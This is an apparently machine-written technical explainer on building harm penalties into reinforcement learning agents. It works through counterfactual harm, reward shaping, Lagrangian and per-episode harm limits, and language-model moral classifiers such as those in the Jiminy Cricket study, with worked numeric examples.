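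h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* would have happened under ā, given a, x and y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

The agent took action a in context x, and the outcome was y. The default action is ā, and y\* represents each outcome it might have led to. U is the affected person's utility, which measures how much they value an outcome. The expected benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

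The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The default is no treatment, and utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Expected benefit: survives, but would have died untreated | 0.3 | 0.4 |
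| Expected harm: dies, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 0.1 |

The two treatments have the same survival rate, and the average patient gains 0.3 from either one, so a penalty on the average loss would be the same for both. The harm from treatment 2 appears only if the loss is calculated for each possible patient before averaging. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and half of them would otherwise have lived, which gives the harm of 0.1.

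Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the change in expected utility. An agent that simply maximizes the patient's utility therefore counts harm and benefit equally and has no preference between the treatments. To make it avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty:

V = U − λh

λ has a different meaning here than in the basic formula for a well-being penalty, which looks similar. When λ = 0, the agent in the basic formula ignores the neighbour, but here the agent still counts the patient's well-being, and a unit of benefit cancels a unit of harm. A positive λ makes each unit of harm count 1 + λ times as much as a unit of benefit, so any positive λ favours treatment 1.

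A harm penalty also differs from ordinary risk aversion. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant manages Alice's $80 investment, which has an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return her $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 whatever happens. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the trade, however cautious it is, and cancels the investment if it is cautious enough. It treats market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalizes counterfactual harm, with leaving the investment alone as the default, never reduces Alice's expected return.

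Richens and colleagues also prove a general result about *factual* objectives, which score an action only by its context and outcome, as the ordinary sum of discounted rewards does. Under mild conditions, for any factual objective, the environment can change in a way that leads an agent maximizing that objective to cause needless harm, even if the agent retrains in the changed environment. Harm is "needless" if another action would be at least as good for the person and less harmful.

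A designer could fix the medical example by penalizing deaths after treatment 2 more heavily, but the right penalty depends on what would happen to untreated patients. If the disease became fatal in every untreated case, treatment 2 would no longer kill anyone who would have lived without it. It would save 80% of patients, compared with 60% for treatment 1, but the old penalty could still steer the agent away from it. The theorem shows that changes like this exist for every such objective, but not how often they occur.

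An applied test used a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to clinical trial data. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and setting λ = 100 lowered the best dose to 17.3 mg. Near the maximum effect, small gains in effectiveness came with large increases in harm, so a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% for a 2% loss of effect.

This approach requires a causal model, because no trial can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The main definitions also cover only one agent taking one action, whereas a robot takes thousands. Simulators make it easier to compare outcomes with and without the robot, because a designer can replay an episode with the same random events and the robot switched off.

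Outside simulators, researchers can sometimes estimate or bound the harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies software that helps an expert choose a label. The software causes harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with its help. Under certain assumptions, the paper's method can estimate or bound the average harm from observational data and keep it below a limit the user sets.

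A rival causal definition of harm roughly requires that the outcome fall below some default level of utility and that any other available action would have turned out better. Richens and colleagues object that this definition labels some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute outside simple models.

### When a penalty cancels itself

A natural way to write H is to penalize the robot when well-being falls and reward it when well-being rises. One version of this does not change the best policy, for a reason that comes from research on speeding up learning.

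Designers often add small rewards for progress, called *reward shaping*, but these can backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an early experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for heading towards a goal and no penalty for heading away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. Give every state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and add

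F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Every policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and the reverse. It is also the only form that guarantees this when nothing more is known about the environment. In a particular environment other changes can be harmless too, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set.

The proof for a finite episode is short. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards are

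(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. In an episode of N steps, only γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state) remains. The agent can't change its first state, so Φ(first state) is the same for every policy. If the final state's potential is zero, the shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

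Now let Φ be λ times the neighbour's well-being. The robot then loses reward when it upsets the neighbour, but it gets the same amount back, after discounting, along the rest of the path. The table shows the calculation for a neighbour whose well-being goes 10, 6, 6, 10 and compares the total with that for a neighbour whose well-being stays at 10, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

| Reward added at each step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Discounted total | Total if the neighbour stays at 10 | Cost of the harm |
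|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based: γ · new − old | −4.6 | −0.6 | +3 | −2.71 | −2.71 | 0 |
| Plain difference: new − old | −4 | 0 | +4 | −0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Losses only: any fall since the last step | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shortfall: any gap below 10 | −4 | −4 | 0 | −7.6 | 0 | 7.6 |

The plain difference looks almost the same as the potential-based term. Its net penalty of 0.76 comes entirely from discounting, because the robot loses 4 now and regains 4 two steps later, when the gain is discounted to 3.24. With γ = 1 the net penalty would be zero, although the neighbour's experience would be no better.

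The penalties in the last two rows do deter harm, but they differ in how they treat its duration. The penalty for losses is 4 whether the neighbour recovers or stays at 6 for the rest of the episode, so the robot has no reason to repair the damage. The penalty for the shortfall grows the longer the harm lasts. If the neighbour were still at 6 after the third step, it would rise from 7.6 to 10.84, so a robot that could repair the damage would have a reason to do so quickly.

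For the first row, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that the potential must be zero wherever an episode stops, including when time runs out. Otherwise, the leftover γᴺΦ(final state) can change the best policy. In his example, one ending earns a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. An agent with the shaping term prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99.

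For a moral term, the designer may want that leftover. If the neighbour's well-being ends at 6 instead of 10 and the final potential is set to zero, the robot also loses no reward for permanent harm. If the final potential is left at the neighbour's actual well-being, the harm lowers the robot's return by 0.729 × 4, or about 2.92. The expected-return reward of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gives the agent the same incentive. It adds a single term at the end, which, discounted back to the start, is γᴺ times α₂ times the others' expected return. This equals the leftover from a potential-based term whose final potential has not been set to zero, apart from a constant that no policy can change.

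A potential-based term can still affect learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one whose initial Q-values include the potentials. A well-being term in this form is therefore an initial estimate that experience overwrites. The robot may keep off the flowers early in training but walk across them once it has learned the task.

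### Caring coefficients in Craft-World

The effect of a working moral term also depends on its weight. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues raised the weight, α₂, from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01 in a turn-taking version of Craft-World, the crafting game in which two agents need the same key to make a box. Just above 0, the first agent began returning the key on its way out, which helped the second agent greatly and reduced its own reward little or not at all. At higher values it left the key near the second agent's entrance, and eventually it carried extra materials to the factory, although leaving extra wood there reduced its reward by 12. By then the two agents' average reward had fallen.

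With α₁ = α₂ = 1 and no discounting, the first agent maximizes the two agents' total points. If α₂ is above 1 and α₁ stays at 1, it will give up more than one of its own points to save the other agent one point.

In a second experiment, both agents acted at once. The second agent followed a fixed routine, taking the key if it was free and otherwise waiting for the first agent to return it. Without the key it could not finish, which reduced its reward by 100. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues varied α₂ (written as α here), and the first agent learned one of three policies depending on the value.

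| First agent's policy | First agent's return | Second agent's return | Total | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 | α < 1/90 |
| Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 | 1/90 < α < 1 |
| Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 | α > 1 |

To find the switching points, compare the first agent's own return plus α times the other's. Returning the key beats keeping it when

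−25 − 33α > −24 − 123α

which simplifies to 90α > 1. Returning the key costs the first agent 1 and saves the second 90, so even a very small weight is enough. Waiting beats going first when

−33 − 25α > −25 − 33α

which simplifies to 8α > 8, or α > 1. Here the first agent gives up 8 so that the second can gain 8, and the total stays the same. Almost all the benefit of caring comes at the first switch, and above α = 1 the agents merely trade places in the queue.

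In the garden example, caring strongly about the owner made the total worse, because building the fence lost the acting agent 50 points and lengthened the third agent's route. If that detour takes 4 extra steps, as it does for the delivery robot, the two agents lose 54 points together and the fence saves the owner 20. The agent builds it when 20α exceeds 54, so when α is above 2.7. At α = 1, the fence would be worth building only if at least four people were going to cross the garden later.

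## Setting how strongly harm counts

In Craft-World, the first agent's behaviour changed at only two values of its caring coefficient. Similarly, changing a penalty weight affects behaviour only at certain values. The delivery robot changes routes at λ = 4/20 = 0.2. This *switching weight* is the reward the robot gains by causing the harm, divided by the size of the harm. The table gives each route's return after the penalty.

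| λ | Short route | Long route | The robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −8 | Short |
| 0.19 | −7.8 | −8 | Short |
| 0.21 | −8.2 | −8 | Long |
| 10 | −204 | −8 | Long |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.19 lowers the robot's return without helping the neighbour, because the robot still crosses the garden. Raising it from 0.21 to 10 doesn't help the neighbour either, because the robot already keeps out. Someone tuning λ by trial and error gets no warning that the robot's behaviour is about to change, and each trial is a full training run.

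Switching weights differ between harms. If a second shortcut saves 6 steps and does a harm of 2, its switching weight is 3, so a robot with λ = 1 avoids the garden but takes the second shortcut. In general, the robot does harm whenever it gains more than λ units of reward per unit of harm.

### Computing the smallest weight that works

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, give an algorithm that calculates the weight. The designer supplies three reward functions. R₀ covers the task, R_N is negative when the agent breaks a moral requirement, and R_E is positive when it does something praiseworthy. The agent learns from

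R₀ + w · (R_N + R_E)

where w, the *ethical weight*, does the job of λ. A policy is *ethical* if no other policy has a higher expected return on either of the two moral rewards. The algorithm looks for a w at which every best policy is ethical and also does the task as well as an ethical policy can.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a weight exists whenever at least one ethical policy does. An unethical policy earns less moral reward than an ethical one, so a large enough w always makes it the worse choice. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so w only has to be large enough to rule out the unethical policy that requires the largest weight. For finite environments, this answers the earlier objection that a big enough reward can always outweigh a fixed penalty.

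The algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the policies that are best for some value of w.
2. Among these, pick out the ones with the highest moral return.
3. Solve for the values of w at which those policies beat all the others in every state.

The example is a small game in which garbage blocks an agent's path. The agent loses 1 per step and earns 20 at its goal. It loses 10 moral points if it throws the garbage at another agent and gains 10 if it pushes the garbage into a bin. Three policies survive the first step, with these expected returns from the starting state:

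| Policy | Task | Requirement | Praise | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | w < 0.24 |
| Harms nobody but ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 < w < 0.7 |
| Puts the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | w > 0.7 |

Sparing the other agent lowers task return by 2.4 points and avoids a loss of 10, so the switching weight is 2.4/10, or 0.24. Using the bin lowers task return by a further 1.68 points and gains 2.4, so the weight for that switch is 1.68/2.4, or 0.7. When Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained an agent in an environment built this way, it learned to use the bin. A designer who only wanted to prevent harm could have chosen any weight between 0.24 and 0.7.

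The method requires a complete model of a finite environment, including how likely each action is to lead to each state, and moral rewards that someone has already written. It also assumes that one policy can do best on both moral rewards at once, which excludes dilemmas in which the most praiseworthy act, such as a rescue, requires breaking a rule. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extends the approach to several agents learning together.

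Requiring the weight to work in every state can make it much larger. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* applies the algorithm to its own simulation and reports a weight of 0.53 when episodes always began in the same state and 3.56 when the policy had to be ethical from any state. The garden example shows why. Suppose the robot is already at the garden gate, where crossing takes 2 more steps and going back around takes 10. The harm is still 20, but the shortcut now saves 8 steps, so the switching weight is 0.4 instead of 0.2.

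Large weights can destabilise learning by forcing overly aggressive policy updates, according to *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), so picking an enormous weight to skip the calculation is risky. A weight barely above the switching point leaves too small a gap between the policies. With w = 0.71, the policy that uses the bin beats the one that ignores it by only 0.024, and an agent with slightly inaccurate Q-values could easily confuse the two.

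The algorithm is also narrower than its name suggests. It finds the penalty weight at which the least harmful policy becomes optimal, no matter how little task reward that policy earns. A designer who would accept a small harm for a large benefit needs another way to set the weight.

### A policy that no fixed weight selects

Some compromises cannot be achieved with any fixed weight λ on harm. Suppose a robot can work in three ways. Policy A is fast and harmful, B is slower and does half the harm, and C is slow and harmless. The last three columns show reward minus λ times harm.

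| Policy | Reward | Harm | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

B beats C only if λ is below 0.6 and beats A only if λ is above 1, so no λ selects B. As λ increases, the robot switches from A to C at 0.8.

B loses because a robot could do better on average by alternating. If it used A in half its episodes and C in the other half, its average reward would be 6 and its average harm 5. B causes the same average harm but earns a reward of only 5. With a fixed weight, only the averages matter, so B scores lower than alternating.

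Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same point for a one-variable optimisation problem. With a coefficient below 1, the penalised solution is the same as if there were no limit, and above 1 it goes much further than the limit requires. They also argue more broadly that a designer usually has a target in mind, such as a maximum level of harm, while a penalty coefficient sets an exchange rate between harm and reward. They tried 20 coefficients, spanning six orders of magnitude, to train a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None met the target exactly, although they acknowledge that a finer search might have found one that did.

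They also argue that stated limits improve accountability. A stated limit is either met or not, and anyone who relaxes it visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement just as much but can look like routine tuning. A stated limit on a moral term is also easier to debate in public. A company could defend "at most five disturbances a day", but few outsiders could tell what a λ of 0.3 permits.

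### A limit on average harm

The alternative is to state the limit and let training find the price. The agent maximises its expected reward subject to

average harm per episode ≤ d

The *Lagrangian method* turns this into a series of ordinary penalty problems. The agent trains on reward minus λ times harm, and after each round the program adjusts λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (Ĥ − d))

Ĥ is the average harm per episode in the latest round, and η is a small step size. λ rises when the agent does more harm than the limit allows and falls when it does less. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ in this setting "a learned price of constraint violation".

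Take the three policies again, with a limit of 5, η = 0.1 and an agent that finds the best policy in every round:

| Round | λ | Best policy | Harm | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 10 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | A | 10 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | C | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | A | 10 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | C | 0 | −0.5 |

From the second round on, the agent alternates between A and C. Its average harm approaches the limit of 5, and its average reward approaches 6, the most that any mixture of the three can earn within that limit. But half the episodes cause a harm of 10, and the agent never uses B. If training stops after round 4, the designer deploys A, which causes twice the permitted harm in every episode.

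Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues found this switching in a simple patrol task in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base. It could achieve this by tossing a coin to choose between the available moves. But with fixed weights, the agent either favours the base or stays in one region forever, except at one exact pair of weights where every policy scores the same. The Lagrangian method made the agent switch back and forth, so it met the requirements over time without learning any single policy that met them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the weights after training and give the agent their current values as part of its state.

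Swings in λ also cause trouble during training. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes that an agent trained with the Lagrangian method often exceeds the limit while it is still learning, which matters if it learns among real people or animals. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduce the swings with a method from control engineering. The ordinary update is based on the accumulated excess of harm. Theirs also uses the current excess and how fast harm is changing, so λ can change before the excess builds up.

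The method is still easier to tune than a fixed weight. On the classification task, Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values as step sizes for a Lagrangian method, and 15 of them reached the 70% target. With those step sizes the classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed coefficient that came closest to the target. A poor step size matters less than a poor fixed weight because it slows the search for the right weight instead of setting the wrong one.

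### A limit in every episode

If the limit of 5 applies to each episode separately, it rules out A and any mixture that includes A. That leaves B and C, and the robot chooses B because 5 is more than 2. Changing the limit from an average to a per-episode limit is enough to select B, which no fixed weight could do.

A *utility function* u combines an episode's total reward and total harm into one score. The designer can average the totals over episodes and then apply u, or apply u to each episode and then average the scores. The two orders can give different results. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) illustrates the per-episode version with medical treatment, where each patient cares about their own cure and side effects, not the average patient's.

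The order makes no difference with a straight-line utility, such as reward minus λ times harm, but it does with a curved one. If the robot loses 0.1 times the square of each episode's harm, A scores 10 − 10 = 0, B scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, and C scores 2, so B wins. Alternating between A and C scores only 1, because the harmless episodes no longer make up for the harmful ones. A designer can therefore use a penalty and still get B, as long as the penalty grows faster than the harm and applies to the episode's total. Squaring the harm at each step would penalize five harms of 1 much less than a single harm of 5.

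Per-episode utilities are harder to train on. Standard methods estimate the value of an action by adding the next reward to the value of what follows, and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that a curved utility doesn't split into a sum like this. Singh and colleagues use an existing solution with two parts. They add the episode's running totals to what the agent observes, and they pay it at each step the change in utility:

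reward at step t = u(totals after step t) − u(totals before step t)

Their utility for a budget of k violations is

u = σ(12 · (k + 0.5 − v)) · R − v

R is the game reward so far and v is the number of violations. The function σ rises smoothly from near 0, when its input is well below zero, to near 1, when its input is well above zero. The agent keeps almost all its game reward while it stays within the budget and loses almost all of it on the first violation beyond the budget. Each violation also subtracts 1 point.

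Here is a made-up episode with k = 1, in which killing a cow earns the agent 2 game points:

| Event | R | v | Utility | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers 10 points | 10 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Kills a cow | 12 | 1 | 10.97 | 0.97 |
| Gathers 8 points | 20 | 1 | 18.95 | 7.98 |
| Kills a second cow | 22 | 2 | −1.95 | −20.90 |

The step rewards add up to −1.95, the utility of the whole episode. The intermediate values cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, but here the final utility remains, which is what the agent should maximise. The sum is exact only when γ = 1.

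The first kill still yields a small net reward, but the second wipes out the whole episode's reward. The agent needs to observe the running totals because they determine whether killing the same cow in the same field is worthwhile.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter version. The agent's state includes its remaining harm budget, which shrinks with every harm. Once the budget falls below zero, every later step carries a large fixed penalty. In theory, an infinite penalty makes the agent stay within the budget with probability one, if any policy can. In practice, the penalty has to be finite. In one task, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes that went over budget, but raising it to 10,000 or more increased the number again, which the paper attributes to numerical problems.

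Their tests used simulated pendulums, a robot arm and navigating robots. On a double pendulum, two methods that limit average cost, one of them Lagrangian, met the limit by being careful from some starting positions and putting the task first from others. A delivery robot that behaved this way could have an acceptable average while always disturbing the houses on one street and never those on another. The Sauté agent stayed within the limit far more consistently, though a few episodes in the navigation task still exceeded it. A Lagrangian update like the one Stooke and colleagues propose made training more stable but gave similar final results, because it still targets the average.

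### Four methods in Craftax

Singh and colleagues, in a preprint from August 2026, compare these approaches in Craftax, the survival game described earlier. Each step with a violation carries a charge of 10. They trained agents on each of their three rules, under the names No Killing, Sustainability (the limit on wood) and Proportional Force (the ban on distant kills). They used four methods:

- a plain penalty of 10, which in some versions also ends the episode after the first or fourth violation
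- a fixed weight on the penalty, from 0.1 to 10
- a Lagrangian limit of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 violations per episode on average
- the per-episode utility, with either no tolerance or a budget of 1, 2 or 4 violations

Each setting had three training runs with different random seeds, and each run lasted a billion steps. Afterwards, every agent played the same version of the game, with no penalties and no early endings, while a detector counted violations. This gave about 2,400 episodes per setting.

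On No Killing, an agent with no moral term scored 37.1 and killed at least one protected creature in 95% of episodes. Strict compliance reduced the score to about 31 with each of the four methods Singh and colleagues used. Between these extremes, the methods offered the same trade-off between average score and average violations, but differed in how the violations were spread over episodes.

Singh and colleagues measure the spread by averaging the violations in the worst tenth of episodes. An agent that kills one creature in every second episode and an agent that kills five in every tenth episode both average 0.5 kills per episode, but their worst tenths average 1 and 5. The table compares three agents with similar scores on No Killing.

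| Agent | Mean score | Episodes with more than one violation | Worst tenth, average violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The budget agent never recorded three violations in an episode, as its utility was meant to ensure. Its advantage over the Lagrangian agent is real but small, about nine episodes in a thousand. Its advantage over the fixed-weight agent is much larger, but that comparison is less even. Singh and colleagues consider it generous to the fixed-weight agent, because that agent has a higher score. But along the shared trade-off, a higher score goes with more killing, so some of the difference in the worst tenth reflects more violations overall. Another fixed-weight agent, with a score of 32.9, had a worst-tenth average of only 1.18.

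The budget agent may also have done better because it, unlike the other agents, could see its running totals. Singh and colleagues tested this by giving the totals to agents with a fixed weight. At a score of 32.5, the worst tenth averaged 1.12 with the totals, close to the 1.18 without them, so the extra information doesn't explain the result. Larger budgets brought no benefit. With budgets of 1, 2 and 4, the score fell from 34.2 to 34.0 to 33.2, while the worst tenth rose from 1.04 to 1.50 to 2.10.

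Sustainability showed a wider gap. At a score of about 34.5, the worst tenth averaged 1.14 violations for the budget agent and 3.73 for the Lagrangian agent, and they went over one violation in 10% and 55% of episodes respectively. This evidence is weaker in other ways, because one seed collapsed and the agents had little incentive to use their budgets. Proportional Force tells us almost nothing about the methods, since even the unconstrained agent hardly ever broke the rule. (A utility fitted to ranked episodes did no better than the hand-written one, and on this dilemma it ranked some worse episodes higher.)

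All the results come from one game, with three seeds per setting. The discount factor of 0.99 makes the per-episode rewards slightly inexact, which shifted scores by up to 3 or 4 points. Kills are a crude measure of well-being, since a quick death counts the same as a slow one.

A harder question is whether it matters morally how kills are spread over episodes. Singh and colleagues argue that good conduct in one episode can't undo harm in another. That is true, but sparing one cow doesn't undo the death of another in the same episode either. When the budget agent and the Lagrangian agent score equally, they kill about the same number of creatures in total, and dying in separate episodes is no better for two cows than dying in the same one. The case for a per-episode limit is stronger when the harms in an episode fall on the same individual or make each other worse, as when an agent keeps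 cutting wood from one small forest.

### Choosing a method

A fixed weight suits a designer who can say how much reward would offset a unit of harm and who thinks that harms simply add up. Ramirez and colleagues criticize fixed penalties but still recommend them for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. If the designer wants the least possible harm, however much task performance suffers, and the environment is small enough to model completely, the algorithm of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues gives the weight directly.

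A Lagrangian limit is better when there is a clear target for the long-run average but no obvious weight to give the harm. Singh and colleagues give the examples of power and bandwidth budgets, where a day of low use makes up for a day of high use. A city might treat the total noise from a fleet of delivery robots the same way. The method is a poor choice if the bad episodes could keep affecting the same people.

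A per-episode budget is right when each episode has its own victim or its own point of no return, as with a patient's course of treatment. The designer then has to choose the right length of time for an episode. For example, if each delivery is an episode and thirty robots pass the same house every day, a limit of one disturbance per delivery still allows thirty disturbances a day.

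## Scoring harm with trained language models

A fixed weight, a Lagrangian limit and a per-episode budget all need a way to measure harm. In Craftax, a program can count dead cows, but most harm can't be counted this way, such as when a delivery robot lies to a neighbour about a lost parcel so that it can finish early. Someone can describe what the robot did in a sentence, and a language model trained on many human judgements can score that sentence.

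### From labels to a penalty

The designer first has people read short descriptions of actions or situations and label each one, for example as wrong or acceptable. The designer then trains a language model to reproduce the labels. The result is a *classifier*, which gives any new description a score. It might give 0.93 to "I trample the neighbour's flowers" and 0.08 to "I walk along the pavement".

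The last step is to choose a *threshold*. The classifier flags any action that scores above it, and the agent receives a fixed penalty only for flagged actions. A lower threshold catches more harmful actions but also flags more harmless ones.

Each of these choices affects what the agent learns to avoid. A classifier trained on judgements of right and wrong may flag a lie that hurts nobody, while one trained on ratings of how pleasant a situation is may not. A yes-or-no flag also ignores severity, so stepping on a daisy and burning down a greenhouse get the same penalty unless the designer adds more categories. And the classifier can only judge the text it receives, so "I take the watch" could describe a theft or a speaker picking up their own watch.

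A designer can also prompt a general language model for its judgement instead of training one specially. *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (Wang, 2024) used a language model's answers directly as a reward signal for moral and social norms, and checked them against human feedback.

### Charging the reward or changing the choice

A flag can affect the agent in two places. Reward shaping uses the basic penalty formula, with the flag as H:

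R_total = R_env − λ · flag

*Policy shaping* leaves the reward alone. It lowers the value of a flagged action when the agent is about to choose:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − κ · flag(a)

Here κ is the size of the deduction. The formulas look alike, but they treat the steps leading up to a harm differently.

Suppose the delivery robot can turn back at the garden gate, which it reaches in 2 steps. As before, crossing from there takes 2 more steps, turning back and taking the long route takes 10, and the long route from the start takes 8. A perfect classifier flags only the crossing, and the charge or deduction is 20.

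With a penalty on the reward, the robot's best option at the gate is to turn back, for a return of −10. Heading for the gate is therefore worth −12, compared with −8 for the long route, so the robot learns to take the long route from the start.

With policy shaping, heading for the gate is still worth −4, because walking up to a gate is harmless and the Q-values come from the task reward alone. So the robot goes to the gate. There, the value of crossing drops from −2 to −22, and the robot turns back. The delivery takes 12 steps. The next one does too, because standard Q-learning still values the gate as if the robot were going to cross.

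In the original garden, the robot's first step commits it to a route. Once it reaches the flower bed, it can only cross, so lowering the value of crossing doesn't change what it does.

| | Charge on the reward | Deduction at the moment of choice |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can turn back at the gate | 8 steps, no harm | 12 steps, no harm |
| The first step commits the robot | 8 steps, no harm | 4 steps, tramples the flowers |

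A designer can fix the problem in the first row by training the Q-values on the actions the robot actually takes, as Ecoffet and Lehman did for their voting agents. The gate is then worth −10 and the robot learns to avoid it, but this doesn't help in the second row.

A reward penalty affects the robot's behavior only after the robot has received it, so the robot has to trample some flowers before it learns to avoid them. Policy shaping works from the start, and it can be added to a trained agent without retraining. However, the classifier has to keep running after training, and if someone removes it, the robot goes back to trampling the flowers.

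The timing also affects what the classifier can judge. In policy shaping, it must score an action before the agent takes it, when the text may only be "I pull the lever". A reward penalty can be calculated after the next paragraph appears, which may report that the lift fell on someone.

### Jiminy Cricket

The first large test of these ideas was *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021). It used 25 text adventure games by Infocom, a 1980s game company, in which the player moves through a story by typing commands such as "search leaves". Over six months, a team of students read more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and wrote 3,712 labels for morally significant events.

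Each label records whether an event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is. For harm to others, the scale has three degrees:

| Degree | Examples |
|---|---|
| 3 | Killing a person, torture |
| 2 | Injury, theft, killing an animal |
| 1 | Trespassing, eavesdropping, lying, hurting an animal |

A failed attempt counts one degree lower, with a minimum of 1. An action counts as immoral if it has a bad aspect, even when something else outweighs it, so stealing medicine to save a life still scores 2. Two annotators who labelled the same 42 scenarios agreed on the degree 95% of the time.

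The *immorality* of an episode is the sum of the degrees of all the harmful actions in it, so three trespasses count as much as one murder. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* notes that a user could weight the degrees differently, for example by counting murder a hundred times as heavily as theft.

The games' own points are a poor guide to morality. In one game, squeezing a lizard to death earns 3 points. Another takes away 10 points for torturing a princess, the same penalty as for disturbing a pile of leaves. In the expert walkthroughs that Hendrycks and colleagues wrote to finish each game efficiently, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

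The agent used one language model to suggest commands and Q-learning to choose among them. The harm classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, further trained on everyday moral judgements. The program put each command into a short sentence, such as "I kill lizard.", and the classifier scored that sentence without any description of the scene.

The classifier was weak. Given a random immoral command and a random one that was not immoral, it scored the immoral one higher 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues used the games' own labels to set the threshold so that the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of the commands that were not immoral. This was a small advantage, since a designer in a new environment wouldn't have those labels.

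They trained every agent on all 25 games from five starting points, because agents that always start at the beginning of a game tend to get stuck there. The table shows averages from the end of training.

| Method | Source of the flags | Immorality per episode | Available points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moral term | None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping, deduction of 10 | Moral classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
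| Policy shaping, deduction of 10 | Well-being model | 2.44 | 3.96% |
| Policy shaping, 10 × the raw score | Moral classifier | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Reward charge of 0.5 | Moral classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Reward charge of 0.5 | Perfect labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, deduction of 10 | Perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Policy shaping with the moral classifier cut immorality by 39%. The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its tables. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, but two of them, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the fall. Without those two, immorality fell by about a quarter.

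Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that policy shaping works better than reward shaping. It led to less harm in 18 of the 25 games, but the two penalties were very different in size. Policy shaping used a penalty of 10, which they chose because it effectively bans an action. Reward shaping used a penalty of 0.5, which would still leave 2.5 points for killing the lizard. Any agent accepts such a trade when λ is below the switching weight, and a larger penalty might have stopped it. The experiment therefore can't show which method is better at equal strength.

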